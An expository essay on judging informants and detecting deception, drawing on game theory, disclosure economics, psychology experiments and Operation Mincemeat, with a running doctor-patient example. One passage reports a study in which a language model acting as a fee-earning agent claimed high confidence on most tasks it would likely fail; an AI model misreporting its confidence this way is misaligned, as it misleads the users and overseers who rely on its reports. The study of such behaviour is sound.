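In Sobel's game, a friend is never mistaken, so one lie exposes an enemy. Real advisers make mistakes, so a false answer doesn't prove that an adviser lied. In *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, Bénabou and Laroque (1992) extended Sobel's model to financial insiders and market gurus whose private information is imperfect. An opportunist with a following can spread a false forecast, trade against the people who believe it, and blame bad luck when it fails. Bénabou and Laroque found that such people can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out". In their model, as Morris summarises it, a bad adviser sometimes tells the truth to build his reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

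A follower would be slow to catch on. Suppose an honest guru's forecasts are right 70% of the time, and an opportunist with equally good information reverses one forecast in five, so that his are right 62% of the time. If a follower starts with odds of 4 to 1 that her guru is honest, a wrong forecast, with a likelihood ratio of 30/38, would lower them to about 3.2 to 1. The next correct forecast would undo part of that. If he is an opportunist, she would need around 190 forecasts on average to reach odds of 4 to 1 against his honesty, and he could become more truthful whenever his reputation slipped. Bénabou and Laroque concluded that where truthfulness is hard to verify, markets may need restrictions on trading by insiders. Such rules would reduce the profit from a false forecast without anyone having to detect it.

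Judging advisers by what they say can also harm honest ones. In Morris's game, a good adviser wants what the decision maker wants, while a bad one always pushes in the same direction, like a broker trying to unload surplus stock. Saying "buy" lowers an adviser's reputation even if the advice is right, because bad advisers say it more often. An honest broker who wants clients to listen to her next year may therefore keep quiet about a good investment. If she cares enough about the future, her advice carries no information. A surgeon who worries about looking greedy has a similar reason to advise against an operation the patient needs.

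### Records made without knowledge

Someone with no information can also produce a perfect record. A tipster writes to 1,024 people about a share, telling half of them that it will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. The next week he writes only to the 512 who received the correct prediction, and splits them in the same way. After ten rounds and 2,046 letters, one person has seen ten correct predictions. He then offers to sell her an eleventh, which has only an even chance of being right.

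The customer is right to treat the record as evidence that the tipster can predict prices, because if he was running this scheme, she had only one chance in 1,024 of seeing ten correct calls. Her mistake is to overlook that almost nobody can predict prices. If schemers outnumber real predictors by a thousand to one among people who send such letters, ten correct calls only bring the odds to about even. And if the tipster introduces her to a friend as a satisfied customer, her story gives the friend no evidence that he can predict prices, because the scheme was certain to produce someone like her.

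The tipster's successes, unlike the doctor's, don't show competence. The customer would learn more by finding out how many other people received letters and what they were told. The tipster can make that difficult by writing to strangers in different towns.

Informants can also improve a record by keeping failures out of it. Arghal and colleagues analysed a game in which an AI agent earns a fee whenever the user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. The agent reports how confident it is before the user decides whether to hand over the task. She sees how well it performs only on tasks she hands over, so an agent that expects to fail can report low confidence, give up the fee and avoid a visible failure.

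The agent can also bluff. If the user assumed every report was honest, she would blame any failure on bad luck, so the agent could safely claim high confidence on every task. Arghal and colleagues therefore found that honest reporting is not an equilibrium. When they had a language model play the agent and told it how likely it was to succeed, it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. Poor self-knowledge can't explain this result, because the model had been given its true chance of success.

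### Goldman's case and Huang's model

Scientists can judge each other's expertise without waiting for outcomes. In Philip Kitcher's account, which Goldman describes, a scientist compares a colleague's views with his own, or relies on the views of other scientists he has already assessed that way. A layperson doesn't know the subject well enough to make this comparison, but she can still compare a prediction with what happened, and this is Goldman's argument for using track records.

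Most laypeople never look up such predictions. They trust scientists whom other scientists respect, and hope that this respect reflects how accurate those scientists' past predictions were. In *Track Records*, Huang tested that hope with a computer model in which simulated scientists estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each one tosses the coin once per round and updates its estimate, some more carelessly than others. The model strongly favors the use of track records, because everyone can see how accurate everyone's past predictions have been and nobody lies.

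In one version, the scientists rate each other but rely only on their own tosses. In the other, they also adopt part of the opinion of those with the best records, and the most selective of them consult only the top 5%. Huang found that the scientists who took advice settled too early on the opinions of a few. As a group, they ended up less accurate, and reputation among them was a poorer guide to who the real experts were.

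This affects laypeople who follow scientific prestige and anyone who assumes that making track records public would solve the problem. It has less effect on a patient who keeps track of one doctor's predictions herself, because she isn't part of a community that copies its leaders.

### The prosecutor's choice of test

A deceiver who has earned trust can exploit it without lying. *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict every defendant. The judge wants the right verdict, and convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, but must report the result truthfully.

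If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect test, the judge would convict only the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions by choosing a less accurate test, one that comes back positive for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones test positive, and so do 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant who tests positive is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts all 60, even though the prosecutor reports every result truthfully.

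The judge knows how the test works and why the prosecutor chose it, but a positive result still rightly makes her more confident that the defendant is guilty. Guilty defendants always test positive and innocent ones do so only three times in seven, so a positive result multiplies the odds of guilt by 7/3, from 3:7 to 1:1. Out of 100 defendants, she would free 30 guilty people if she ignored the test and acquitted everyone, and she convicts 30 innocent people if she follows it. Her error rate is the same either way, because the prosecutor designed the test so that all the benefit goes to him.

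The prosecutor depends on the judge seeing the whole procedure. Suppose he could secretly run the test twice, with independent errors, and show her a positive result if he got one. About 67% of innocent defendants would then test positive at least once. A positive result would mean only a 39% chance of guilt, so a judge who suspected this would acquit.

If she could bind herself in advance to convict only when guilt was at least 90% probable, his best test would lead her to convict all 30 guilty defendants and only about three innocent ones. But she would have to keep to that rule even when a case with an 80% chance of guilt came before her and she wanted to convict. A prosecutor who expected her to give in would have no reason to order the better test.

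The patient's doctor may have a similar choice. One scan might show wear in everyone who needs surgery but also in many people who don't, while another distinguishes the two groups better. The doctor can order the first scan and report exactly what it shows. The patient would have to know about the second scan to see that he had chosen the less informative one.

### Which truths, and by what rule

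The judge knows the prosecutor's procedure. In the LessWrong essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considered a listener who may not know the speaker's. A "clever arguer" is trying to sell a box that may contain a diamond. He must tell the truth but can leave things out. If the box has enough features, some will probably suggest that it holds a diamond, and he can mention only those. A listener who took each one at face value would end up believing whatever the arguer wanted.

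Yudkowsky explained the mistake with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely beforehand. Someone tosses it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. How much a listener can infer about the coin depends on why they were told about those three tosses. Yudkowsky worked out the first two cases below, and the last is closer to what a salesman would do.

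| How the speaker chose what to report | Odds that the coin favours heads | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Decided beforehand to report tosses 4, 6 and 9, whatever they were | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Reports every head and no tails | 1 to 16 | 6% |
| Names three heads, picked at random, whenever there are at least three | 1.4 to 1 | 59% |

The words are the same each time, and they are true. In the second case, the silence about the other seven tosses shows that they were tails. In the third case, the salesman would have found three heads to mention about 70% of the time even if the coin favoured tails, so his report is only weak evidence.

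If a doctor lists three findings in favour of an operation, the patient learns very little by checking that all three are on the scan. She needs to know how many findings he had to choose from and whether he would have mentioned any that pointed the other way. Only someone who has looked at the whole scan can tell her that, and the doctor knows it. She can at least choose what to ask for, such as the result of every test on her file, so that his preferences don't determine which results she hears.

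### Misleading people with the truth

Paltering is psychologists' term for misleading someone with true statements. Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues (2017), in *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, asked 96 psychology students what they would say in seven awkward situations. In one, a man comes home from Las Vegas having won $2,000 at poker and lost $4,500 at other games. His wife, who believes he has overcome his gambling problem, asks whether he gambled. The students could choose the truth, a lie ("I didn't gamble"), an uninformative remark ("there were a lot of people gambling") or a misleading truth ("I won $2000 playing Poker").

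The students chose the full truth 37% of the time, a misleading truth equally often, uninformative remarks 15% of the time and lies only 10%. Another experiment, *Deceptive Communication*, also found that people with a conflict of interest preferred evasion to direct lies, especially when they could evade by telling part of the truth. The students chose from a list of answers on behalf of imaginary people, so their choices show what they found acceptable, not whether the wife would have believed them. Still, a questioner who checked only for false statements would have missed most of their attempts to deceive.

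Sobel's later paper *Lying and deception in games* defines a message as deceptive if the speaker could have sent another that left the listener with beliefs closer to the truth. This definition covers the gambler. It also implies that people can deceive without lying, and that a listener who ignores the message can't be deceived.

Paltering is risky because a true statement may help the listener more than the speaker intended. The gambler's wife, for example, now knows that he was at the poker table. Ransom and colleagues used a treasure-hunting game to measure how people weigh this risk. A pirate and an explorer look at four maps, and only the pirate knows which is genuine. The pirate has to reveal a few places where treasure really is buried, but he wants the explorer to pick a wrong map. He can give a hint that is helpful, one that fits all four maps equally well, or one that misleads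 by suggesting a wrong map.

In the first experiment, 120 students played the pirate. They used a misleading hint less often the more maps it ruled out, and overall they preferred to be uninformative. Telling them that more of the pirate's crew were deceivers, which should have made the explorer more suspicious, had no detectable effect. The second experiment, with 76 adults after exclusions, made the explorer's suspicion explicit, and people chose misleading hints much more often when he thought the hint came from a teammate than from an opponent.

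So a patient who shows her suspicion may get fewer misleading truths and more answers that tell her nothing. That is some improvement, since she is more likely to notice an empty answer than a misleading one. She can also ask the doctor what on the scan counts against operating. Favourable findings don't answer that question, so he must give her the unfavourable ones, lie, or avoid answering.

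## Refusing to answer, and what a refusal reveals

When a patient asks her doctor for the reasons against operating, he may say, "I'd rather not go into that." This is an open refusal, because he lets her see that he is withholding an answer. He could instead pretend that the scan is too blurred to tell, give a reply that only sounds like an answer, or start talking about her recovery. If he does any of these well, she won't notice that he kept something back, so she won't wonder why.

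### Non-answers that pass for answers

*Evasion In Question-Answer Argumentation* (1998), a conference paper, distinguishes open refusals from indirect answers and evasions. An indirect answer implies an answer without stating it. If a professor asks Jim whether he did all the reading and Jim says "I got through a lot of it", he implies that he didn't. An evasion seems to imply an answer but doesn't give one.

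The researchers gave each of 474 students in Arizona one of 27 short exchanges and asked them to rate the reply. The students found evasions more relevant, responsive and reasonable than open refusals, but could not agree on what the evasions meant. They weren't completely fooled, because whatever kind of reply they read, they tended to choose "I am not going to answer you now" as the best paraphrase. A patient in the middle of a conversation has less time to notice that a question hasn't been answered. The paper argues that evasions do more harm than open refusals because a questioner who thinks she has her answer moves on, though the experiment didn't test whether the students would have asked again.

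Feigning ignorance hides a refusal only where real ignorance is plausible. One of the paper's examples of an open refusal is Jim replying "I don't know" when asked whether he did the reading. Nobody would take this for ignorance, because he must know. A doctor who says "I can't tell from this scan" could be hiding a refusal, because honest doctors sometimes can't tell.

### Why silence unravels

When a surgeon openly refuses to reveal his grade, a patient can reason about why. Suppose an inspectorate has graded every surgeon from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with equal numbers in each grade. Each surgeon has a certificate of his grade, which he can show without expense or trouble but can't forge. He wants patients to think his grade is as high as possible, and they know this. What should a patient think of a surgeon who won't show his certificate?

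If no surgeon showed his certificate, she would have to assume the average grade, 3. Surgeons with a 4 or 5 would then do better by showing theirs. Once they do, only surgeons with grades 1 to 3 are silent. She would then assume a 2 for each of them, so surgeons with a 3 would also do better by showing their certificates.

| Grades still silent | Average grade behind silence | Who gains by showing the certificate |
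|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | nobody |

Economists call this unravelling, and usually credit it to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separately in 1981. The surgeons don't have to go through the steps one at a time, because everyone can work out the result in advance. All the surgeons except those with the lowest grade, 1, show their certificates, and the patient correctly concludes that any surgeon who doesn't show one has a 1.

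The reasoning also applies to vague answers. *Motivated Skepticism* (Hagenbach and Saucet, 2025) gives the example of a student described as "in the top ten". A sceptical reader concludes that the student came tenth, since anyone who came ninth would have had a reason to say so.

Unlike most of the patient's checks, this one works better when the informant expects it. A surgeon with a 4 shows his certificate because he knows how she will interpret silence.

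### Where the argument breaks down

Unlike the surgeons in the example, who can prove their grades, many honest informants can't prove what they know. A doctor who has looked for reasons against operating and found none has no certificate to prove it. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) notes that unravelling can fail when some informants have no message that would distinguish them from all the others, whatever the questioner believes. In that case, the patient can't treat silence as an admission.

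Proof may also be expensive. Suppose showing the certificate costs a surgeon as much as losing one and a quarter grades in the patient's opinion. Surgeons with a 4 or 5 still show theirs, so those who stay silent average a 2. A surgeon with a 3 would end up with the equivalent of 1.75 if he paid, so he keeps quiet, and the patient can't tell him from a surgeon with a 1. A smaller cost need not have this effect. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that complete unravelling remains possible unless some informant other than the worst would do worse by paying for proof than by being taken for the worst. At one and a quarter grades, a surgeon with a 2 would do worse by paying. But where neighbouring types of informant hardly differ, even a tiny cost prevents complete unravelling. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) finds this in a model where informants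 differ only in how old their information is. The older it gets, the less difference a little more age makes, so informants with stale information don't pay to prove its date.

A better grade may not help a surgeon if the patient only decides whether to accept him. Suppose she will accept any surgeon whose expected grade is at least 3, and she accepts all the surgeons when they all stay silent. A surgeon with a 5 then gains nothing by showing his certificate, so they can all keep staying silent, and those with a 1 are accepted too. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) reviews earlier work in which limited choices like hers let informants withhold some information.

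The questioner also has to know what the informant wants her to believe. Scepticism means assuming whatever he would least like her to think, and she can't work out what that is if she doesn't know whether he is a surgeon who wants to operate or one who is afraid of being sued. Even an informant with good news may have a reason to keep quiet. A company may withhold good results this year because publishing them could make it harder to withhold bad results next year.

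### When the informant may have nothing to tell

In 1985 the economist Ronald Dye analysed a simpler reason for silence: the informant may not have the information. Suppose half of all surgeons have never been graded, can't prove it, and are as good on average as the rest. Surgeons graded 3, 4 or 5 show their certificates, while those graded 1 or 2 say nothing and pass for ungraded.

Of 100 surgeons, 50 then stay silent because they have no grade and 20 because they have a bad one. The silent surgeons' average quality is about 2.6, so a surgeon with a 2 would lose by showing his certificate, and unravelling stops there. Silence lowers the patient's estimate of a surgeon from 3 to about 2.6, but if she treated every silent surgeon as a 1, she would underrate most of them.

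Bad surgeons can hide more when real ignorance is more common. If only one surgeon in ten were ungraded, silence would imply an average of about 1.7, so surgeons with a 2 would do better to show their certificates. Hagenbach and Saucet cite two laboratory experiments, from 1991 and 2003, in which unravelling failed more often when the informant was less likely to be informed.

The patient could ask the inspectorate for a list of the surgeons it has graded. The list wouldn't include the grades, but a graded surgeon could no longer pass for an ungraded one. It is harder to find out how much an informant knows when no such list exists. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a common theme in this research, that unravelling fails when the questioner doesn't know how much evidence the informant has and he can't prove that he has no more. A doctor who mentions two findings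 may have seen two or ten. Tests of ability have the same problem, since an informant who refuses to factor a large number looks like one who can't.

### Are people suspicious enough?

Unravelling also requires questioners to draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a game in which a sender learns a number and either reveals it truthfully to a receiver or stays silent. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more the closer the guess is to the number, and the sender earns more the higher the guess is.

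Senders revealed good numbers and hid bad ones. How much they hid depended strongly on how they expected receivers to guess, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A patient seldom gets such feedback, because she rarely finds out what a doctor declined to tell her.

In *Naivety about hidden information*, Montero and Sheth (2019) repeated the version without feedback, with minor changes, at the University of Nottingham. Each of 34 senders played 30 rounds, with two receivers per round, and the numbers ran from 1 to 5. In theory, senders should have revealed every number except perhaps 1.

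| Number | How often senders revealed it | Times they hid it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 196 |
| 2 | 27% | 193 |
| 3 | 63% | 68 |
| 4 | 84% | 29 |
| 5 | 90% | 17 |

The hidden numbers averaged 1.96. Receivers guessed 2.26 on average, which is below the average of all five numbers, 3, so they understood that silence was bad news but underestimated how bad it was.

Receivers would have made a different mistake by following the theory and always guessing 1 after silence. More than 60% of the hidden numbers were higher than 1. Under the payment rule, always guessing 1 after silence would have earned a receiver about 85 points a round, compared with about 93 for always guessing 2. In the theory, senders reason perfectly, but these senders didn't. They hid more than a third of their 3s, even though revealing a 3 earned about 57 points and hiding it could be expected to earn 28 at most. A questioner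 should therefore interpret silence by how similar informants actually behave, if she can find out.

Montero and Sheth also tried to make receivers more suspicious. In one set of sessions, the two receivers could discuss their guesses for up to a minute. In another, the number was a restaurant's hygiene rating, which the owner could display or not. The average guesses after silence were 2.23 and 2.19, and neither change made a significant difference. At the time, restaurants in England could choose whether to display their real ratings, while the law in Wales and Northern Ireland required them to. If customers reasoned as the theory assumes, a legal requirement would add very little.

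People may also avoid a sceptical reading because they don't like the conclusion. Hagenbach and Saucet ran a similar game with 464 people, in which senders could give an exact number or a range such as "3 to 5". For some receivers the number was a meaningless rank. For others it was their own rank in an intelligence test they had just taken, although the senders didn't know this. When a sceptical reading of a vague message implied that these receivers had done badly in the test, they were significantly less sceptical than those given meaningless ranks. When it implied that they had done well, they were no more sceptical than that group.

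A patient who fears an operation may read too much hope into a vague answer about her spine. Her doctor knows about this fear, so he can often predict which of his refusals to answer she will excuse.

### Refusing by policy

Some informants refuse so regularly that a refusal reveals nothing. A government agency, for example, may say that it can "neither confirm nor deny" a report. This is called a Glomar response, after the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. When a journalist later requested records of the CIA's attempts to keep the story out of the press, the agency refused to confirm or deny that it had any.

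A policy of refusing to answer protects a secret only if the informant also refuses when there is nothing to hide. Suppose a tenth of a navy's submarines carry nuclear weapons. If the navy denies that each unarmed submarine carries them and refuses to comment on the others, a refusal shows that a submarine is armed. If it refuses every time, the probability that a given submarine is armed stays at 10%. If it carelessly issues denials for half of the unarmed submarines, a refusal raises that probability to about 18%.

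Unravelling makes it hard for a navy to keep refusing to say whether its submarines carry nuclear weapons. Whenever a submarine carrying none wants to enter a port that bans them, the navy would benefit from saying so. But each time it does, its next refusal looks more suspicious. To keep the policy, the navy has to accept looking as if it might have something to hide, even when it doesn't.

In *Meta-Honesty*, an essay on how to be honest without always telling the truth, Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends a policy of refusing to answer certain kinds of questions. He thinks an honest person needn't lie about which submarines carry nuclear weapons, or about whether he secretly wrote a certain book, because most listeners will understand if he consistently declines to answer such questions.

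He doesn't think the policy can cover everything. Suppose he spent last night hiding someone who was wanted for selling marijuana, and a friend asks what he was doing. "I can't confirm or deny" would protect the secret only if he also said it after ordinary evenings at home. Since he might one day want to hide almost anything, he would have to refuse to answer almost every question.

A policy of refusing to answer also depends on the questioner's tolerance. Federal agents looking for the fugitive wouldn't know that Yudkowsky always answered this way, and he expects that they would "not be very impressed". If Nazis at the door asked about Jews in the attic, a refusal would be disastrous. In a less extreme case, an employee who declines to tell his manager whether he is looking for another job may be fired.

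Even friends may resent a person's silence more than that person expects. Yudkowsky cites *The surprising costs of silence*, which reports seven experiments with 3,883 people. Speakers often thought leaving something out was more ethical than telling a well-meant lie, but their listeners often thought the lie was more ethical.

A questioner who punishes refusals gets fewer of them, but some of the informants who would have refused will lie to her instead. If she tolerates refusals, she at least knows which questions went unanswered.

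Yudkowsky himself proposes being at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and completely truthful about when he would lie. He might say, for example, that he would lie to protect a fugitive, but would refuse to answer rather than lie to hide a secret date. If he then says he stayed at home last night, his friend can rule out the date but not the fugitive. This helps her only if he is truthful about his rules, and a deceiver could falsely claim to follow the same ones.

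### Refusing in order to mislead

Once a questioner treats refusals as evidence, a deceiver can mislead her by refusing to answer. Suppose the patient asks her doctor whether she has a fracture, a tumour or nerve damage. He truthfully rules out the first two, but says he would rather not discuss the nerve before the operation. The scan shows no nerve damage, but she infers from his refusal that it does, and agrees to surgery.

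Her inference would be reasonable if he were honest. Suppose she starts with a 10% probability of nerve damage. Honest doctors who find damage decline to discuss it 90% of the time, perhaps because they want a specialist to confirm it first, and those who find none decline 10% of the time. A refusal then raises the probability to 50%. But a doctor who wants the operation to go ahead would decline whatever the scan showed. If one doctor in five is like that, a refusal raises the probability only to about 27%. If she knew her own doctor was one of them, his refusal should leave the probability at 10%.

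His frank answers about the fracture and the tumour strengthen the trick, because they suggest that he declines only when he has a reason. The trick resembles misleading someone with selected true statements, but is even safer for him. If she later learns that the nerve was healthy, she can't point to anything false he said, and her record of his answers will contain only the two true ones.

A sceptical patient assumes that her doctor's silence hides bad news. This is meant to guard against a doctor who wants to hide bad news, but it benefits one who wants her to believe the worst. Hagenbach and Saucet's game shows that the correct inference depends on the informant's motive. When they paid senders for low guesses instead of high ones, a receiver who heard "1 to 3" should have inferred a 3, not a 1. Likewise, a patient who suspects that her doctor profits from operating should suspect that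 his silence conceals a healthy nerve.

She can make the trick riskier by asking about his policy before he sees the scan: "If you found nothing wrong with the nerve, would you tell me?" If he says that he never discusses a scan before an operation, she will learn nothing about the nerve from a later refusal, and he would break his own rule by answering her questions about the fracture and the tumour. If he says that he would tell her, a later refusal implies that he found damage, and another doctor who reads the scan can show that the implication was false.

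## False answers built to pass the checks

If the patient's questions make a misleading refusal too risky, the doctor can lie and tell her that her spine has narrowed and she needs an operation. The lie has to be consistent with everything she might compare it with.

### What a false answer has to fit

A doctor who falsely reports a narrowing in a patient's spine must make it match what she already knows, such as where it hurts and what the hospital's leaflet says. It must also match what she could find out later, what he told her at earlier appointments, and what his colleague will say if she asks him. The liar has to work out these matches himself, while an honest doctor who reads the scan correctly gets most of them without trying, because they all depend on the same spine.

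This work grows faster than the story does. Five statements form 10 pairs that might contradict each other, ten form 45, and twenty form 190. The story can also conflict with outside facts. Suppose a liar has to guess at facts he can't see, and each guess independently has a 90% chance of being right. A story that depends on ten such facts fits them all about 35% of the time, and one that depends on twenty, about 12% of the time.

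A liar can avoid most of the work of making false answers pass if he knows which facts the questioner will check. Caminada, in *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*, considers a client who is an expert in one small part of her adviser's field, and who can test his advice on that part and assume that the rest is about as good. An adviser who expects this will find out what his clients are likely to know and take care only there. Caminada's example is a magazine on international politics that called "may you live in interesting times" a Chinese saying. It isn't one, but most Western readers think it is, so the mistake was unlikely to lose the magazine any subscribers. Caminada thinks the magazine would not have dared to make the same mistake about an English saying. The magazine was careless rather than dishonest, but a liar can use the same knowledge of his audience to decide where to lie.

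### Mostly true stories

The easiest lie changes one thing and leaves everything else true. The doctor can describe the whole scan accurately except for one harmless feature, which he calls a narrowing. Everything the patient can check will then be correct.

Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, asked 1,042 people to write a true account of something that had happened to them and another version with lies that would gain them some advantage. One participant described a car crash. In her false version, meant to get more money for the damage, the other car came at high speed and badly hurt her mother's leg. Both versions gave the same details about the dog, the traffic and the stop sign.

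On average, people marked about a third of the false version as lies, partly because they were told to alter a real event rather than invent a new one. But they could choose where their lies came from, and they based 36% of them on their own past experiences, slightly more than the share they imagined. The best of several computer models told the true versions from the false ones 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better on accounts with more lies, so a liar who changes less is harder to catch.

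A doctor who falsely claims that a patient needs an operation can describe the scan of an earlier patient who did need it. His answers will be detailed and consistent because they are true of the earlier patient.

Hiding something may still affect how people tell the true parts of their story. Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Indicators of Omission Lies*, sent 145 people to follow a person who held two meetings, and told some of them to leave out one or both meetings when they reported back. The researchers compared only the parts of the reports that everyone could give truthfully. People who were hiding a meeting used more stock details, such as "eventually we got to the park". A liar who knew this could safely add particulars from the true part of his day.

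### What a lie costs

Even if nobody checks, lying takes effort and may trouble the liar's conscience. The economist Navin Kartik analysed these burdens in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009). In his model, an informant wants the questioner to believe that some quantity is higher than it is, and the burden of lying grows the further his claim is from the truth. Kartik found that almost all such informants exaggerate.

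A questioner who knows this can correct for some of it. Suppose surgeons grade themselves from 1 to 5, and each finds it worth adding one grade but not two. A surgeon who claims a 3 must be a 2. But 4s and 5s all claim a 5, because no higher grade exists, so the questioner can't tell them apart. In Kartik's model, some informants always bunch at the top like this, no matter how much lying would hurt them.

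Deterrents of this kind limit how far a lie departs from the truth, but that distance may have little to do with the harm the lie does. The doctor's lie may be wrong by only a few millimetres of bone, but that is enough to send the patient to surgery.

### Operation Mincemeat

In the spring of 1943, British intelligence officers designed a false story around the checks they expected the Germans to make. The Allies were about to invade Sicily and wanted Germany to expect landings in Greece and Sardinia instead. Ewen Montagu and Charles Cholmondeley dressed a dead man as a Royal Marines courier, "Major William Martin", and attached a briefcase of letters to him. A submarine released the body off Huelva, Spain, where German intelligence had good contacts.

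| Check the British expected | What they prepared |
|---|---|
| Spanish doctors examine the body | A man whose real cause of death the doctors were unlikely to find, wearing a life jacket |
| Someone looks up the officer | A surname that several real Royal Marines officers shared, and later an entry in a published casualty list |
| Someone asks whether his belongings suggest a real life | Love letters, a photograph of a fiancée, a bill for an engagement ring, a bank's letter about his overdraft and theatre ticket stubs |
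| Someone asks why he was carrying secret letters | A letter from Lord Mountbatten introducing him as an expert on landing craft |
| Someone watches how the British react | Urgent requests to Spain for the papers |

The most important letter was from General Archibald Nye to General Harold Alexander, both real people. It mentioned Sicily as a cover target, a place the Allies would only pretend to attack. If German spies or aircrews then saw real preparations to attack Sicily, their accurate reports would fit the false story.

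The Spanish authorities let the Germans copy the letters before returning them. Admiral Dönitz recorded that, in a discussion on 14 May, Hitler disagreed with Mussolini's view that Sicily was the most likely target. Hitler took the captured letter as confirmation that the main attacks would be on Sardinia and the Peloponnese, in southern Greece. Germany sent an armoured division from France to Greece, and the Allies landed in Sicily on 10 July.

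Hitler believed the letter, but how much it changed his mind is less clear, because he already feared an attack in the Balkans and other Allied deceptions encouraged that fear. His fear also helped the story pass, since questioners check an answer less carefully when it confirms what they already think.

### Watching and listening

The patient can't test the doctor's story the way German intelligence could have tested Major Martin's, so she may try to judge whether he is lying from how he talks. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 judges without special training or aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, recognising 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

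If the patient is as good as the average judge and decides her doctor is truthful, the likelihood ratio is 61/53, or about 1.15. Her confidence in him should rise from 80% to about 82%. If she decides he is lying, she should be slow to act. Experiments of this kind usually contain as many lies as truths, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data with that in mind. Lying doctors are presumably less common. If one in twenty doctors were lying and patients recognized truths and lies at the same rates as in the experiments, only about 6% of the doctors they suspected would be liars.

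Liars can also copy the signs of honesty that people look for. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2022), in *Lie Detection*, give this as one reason why facial expressions and other behaviour are poor evidence of whether someone is lying. For example, liars smile because truthful people often do.

### Asking again

Brennen and Magnussen (2022) reviewed methods for detecting lies from what people say. They report that researchers agree nobody has demonstrated a simple verbal sign of lying that people can detect, and they recommend looking for contradictions instead.

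How well this works depends on what the questioner compares. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* reports four meta-analyses covering 52 studies and about 4,370 people. The effect size in the table is the gap between the average liar and the average truth-teller, in standard deviations. The last column converts this gap into the share of people a questioner would classify correctly with the best possible cut-off, assuming that half are lying and that both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread.

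| Where the questioner looks for inconsistency | Effect size | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Within one statement | 0.22 | 54% |
| Between one person's statements | 0.05 | 51% |
| Between the statements of people in a group | 0.39 (not significant) | 58% |
| Between a statement and the evidence | 1.38 | 75% |

The patient who asks her doctor to point to the trouble again a week later is checking whether one person's statements agree with each other. Liars were as consistent as truth-tellers on this measure, and the data were nearly ten times as likely if the two groups do not differ as if they do. Most people regard inconsistency as a sign of lying, so a liar has good reason to memorise his story.

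### Unexpected questions

A liar can only memorise answers to the questions he expects. In *Outsmarting the Liars*, researchers interviewed people who said they had eaten lunch together at a restaurant, some of whom were lying. The interviewer saw each person alone and began with questions that liars had probably prepared for. The interviewer then asked unexpected questions about where things were and the order of events, and asked each person to draw the restaurant. By comparing answers to the unexpected questions within each group, the researchers could correctly classify up to 80% of liars and truth-tellers. The drawings were especially useful.

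That was the best result from one early study. The newer meta-analysis, which pools studies of groups interviewed in various ways, doesn't establish whether liars' stories agree less than truth-tellers'. The method also loses its advantage as liars learn about it. Two people who had read the restaurant study could visit the restaurant and agree on a drawing before the interview. The interviewer would then need new questions, or too many possible questions for anyone to rehearse them all.

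Unexpected questions are less useful against an expert who has the evidence in front of him. The people who lied about lunch couldn't look at the restaurant when they were questioned. But if the patient asks what is two centimetres to the left of the narrowing, the doctor can look at the scan and tell her the truth.

### Keeping evidence back

A questioner who has evidence of her own can do much better by not showing it too soon. Psychologists call this the strategic use of evidence. Vrij, Leal and colleagues give the example of a suspected shoplifter whom a camera recorded in the shop at the time of the theft. The police ask him to describe his day before they mention the camera. If he never mentions the shop, he may have forgotten it or be hiding something. If they had shown him the recording first, he could have included an innocent visit to the shop in his story.

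Researchers usually test this by having some volunteers commit a mock crime and others do something harmless, then interviewing them all. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often than innocent ones did, and that they contradicted it more when interviewers revealed it late or gradually than at the start. According to the review, small studies may have distorted the size of some of these effects. The newer meta-analysis found the same pattern, with an effect size of 1.38, by far the largest for any kind of inconsistency it examined.

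Liars who know about the technique change their behaviour. In *Countermeasures Against the Strategic Use of Evidence Technique* (2015), researchers told some mock suspects which tactics the interviewer was likely to use. Guilty suspects who were warned were more forthcoming than those who weren't, but less forthcoming than innocent suspects. A liar who knows the technique still doesn't know what evidence the police have, so he risks either admitting things they might never have found out or denying things they can prove.

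Suppose there are ten facts about the suspect's day that a camera or witness might have recorded, and the police know two of them. If he denies three of the ten, he has a 53% chance of contradicting the police's evidence. If he denies only one, the chance falls to 20%. A careful liar therefore admits as much as he can. For example, he says he went to the shop and bought nothing, which is also what an innocent customer who bought nothing would say.

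The patient could use this technique by asking another doctor to read the scan first and not telling her own doctor. He could foresee that some patients do this, but he wouldn't know whether she had.

### Counting checkable details

A questioner with no evidence can use the verifiability approach and count the details that someone could confirm, such as things the informant did with a named person, in front of an identifiable witness or on camera. Liars need details to sound convincing, but checkable ones could expose them, so they tend to offer details that nobody can check, such as what they were thinking on a walk alone.

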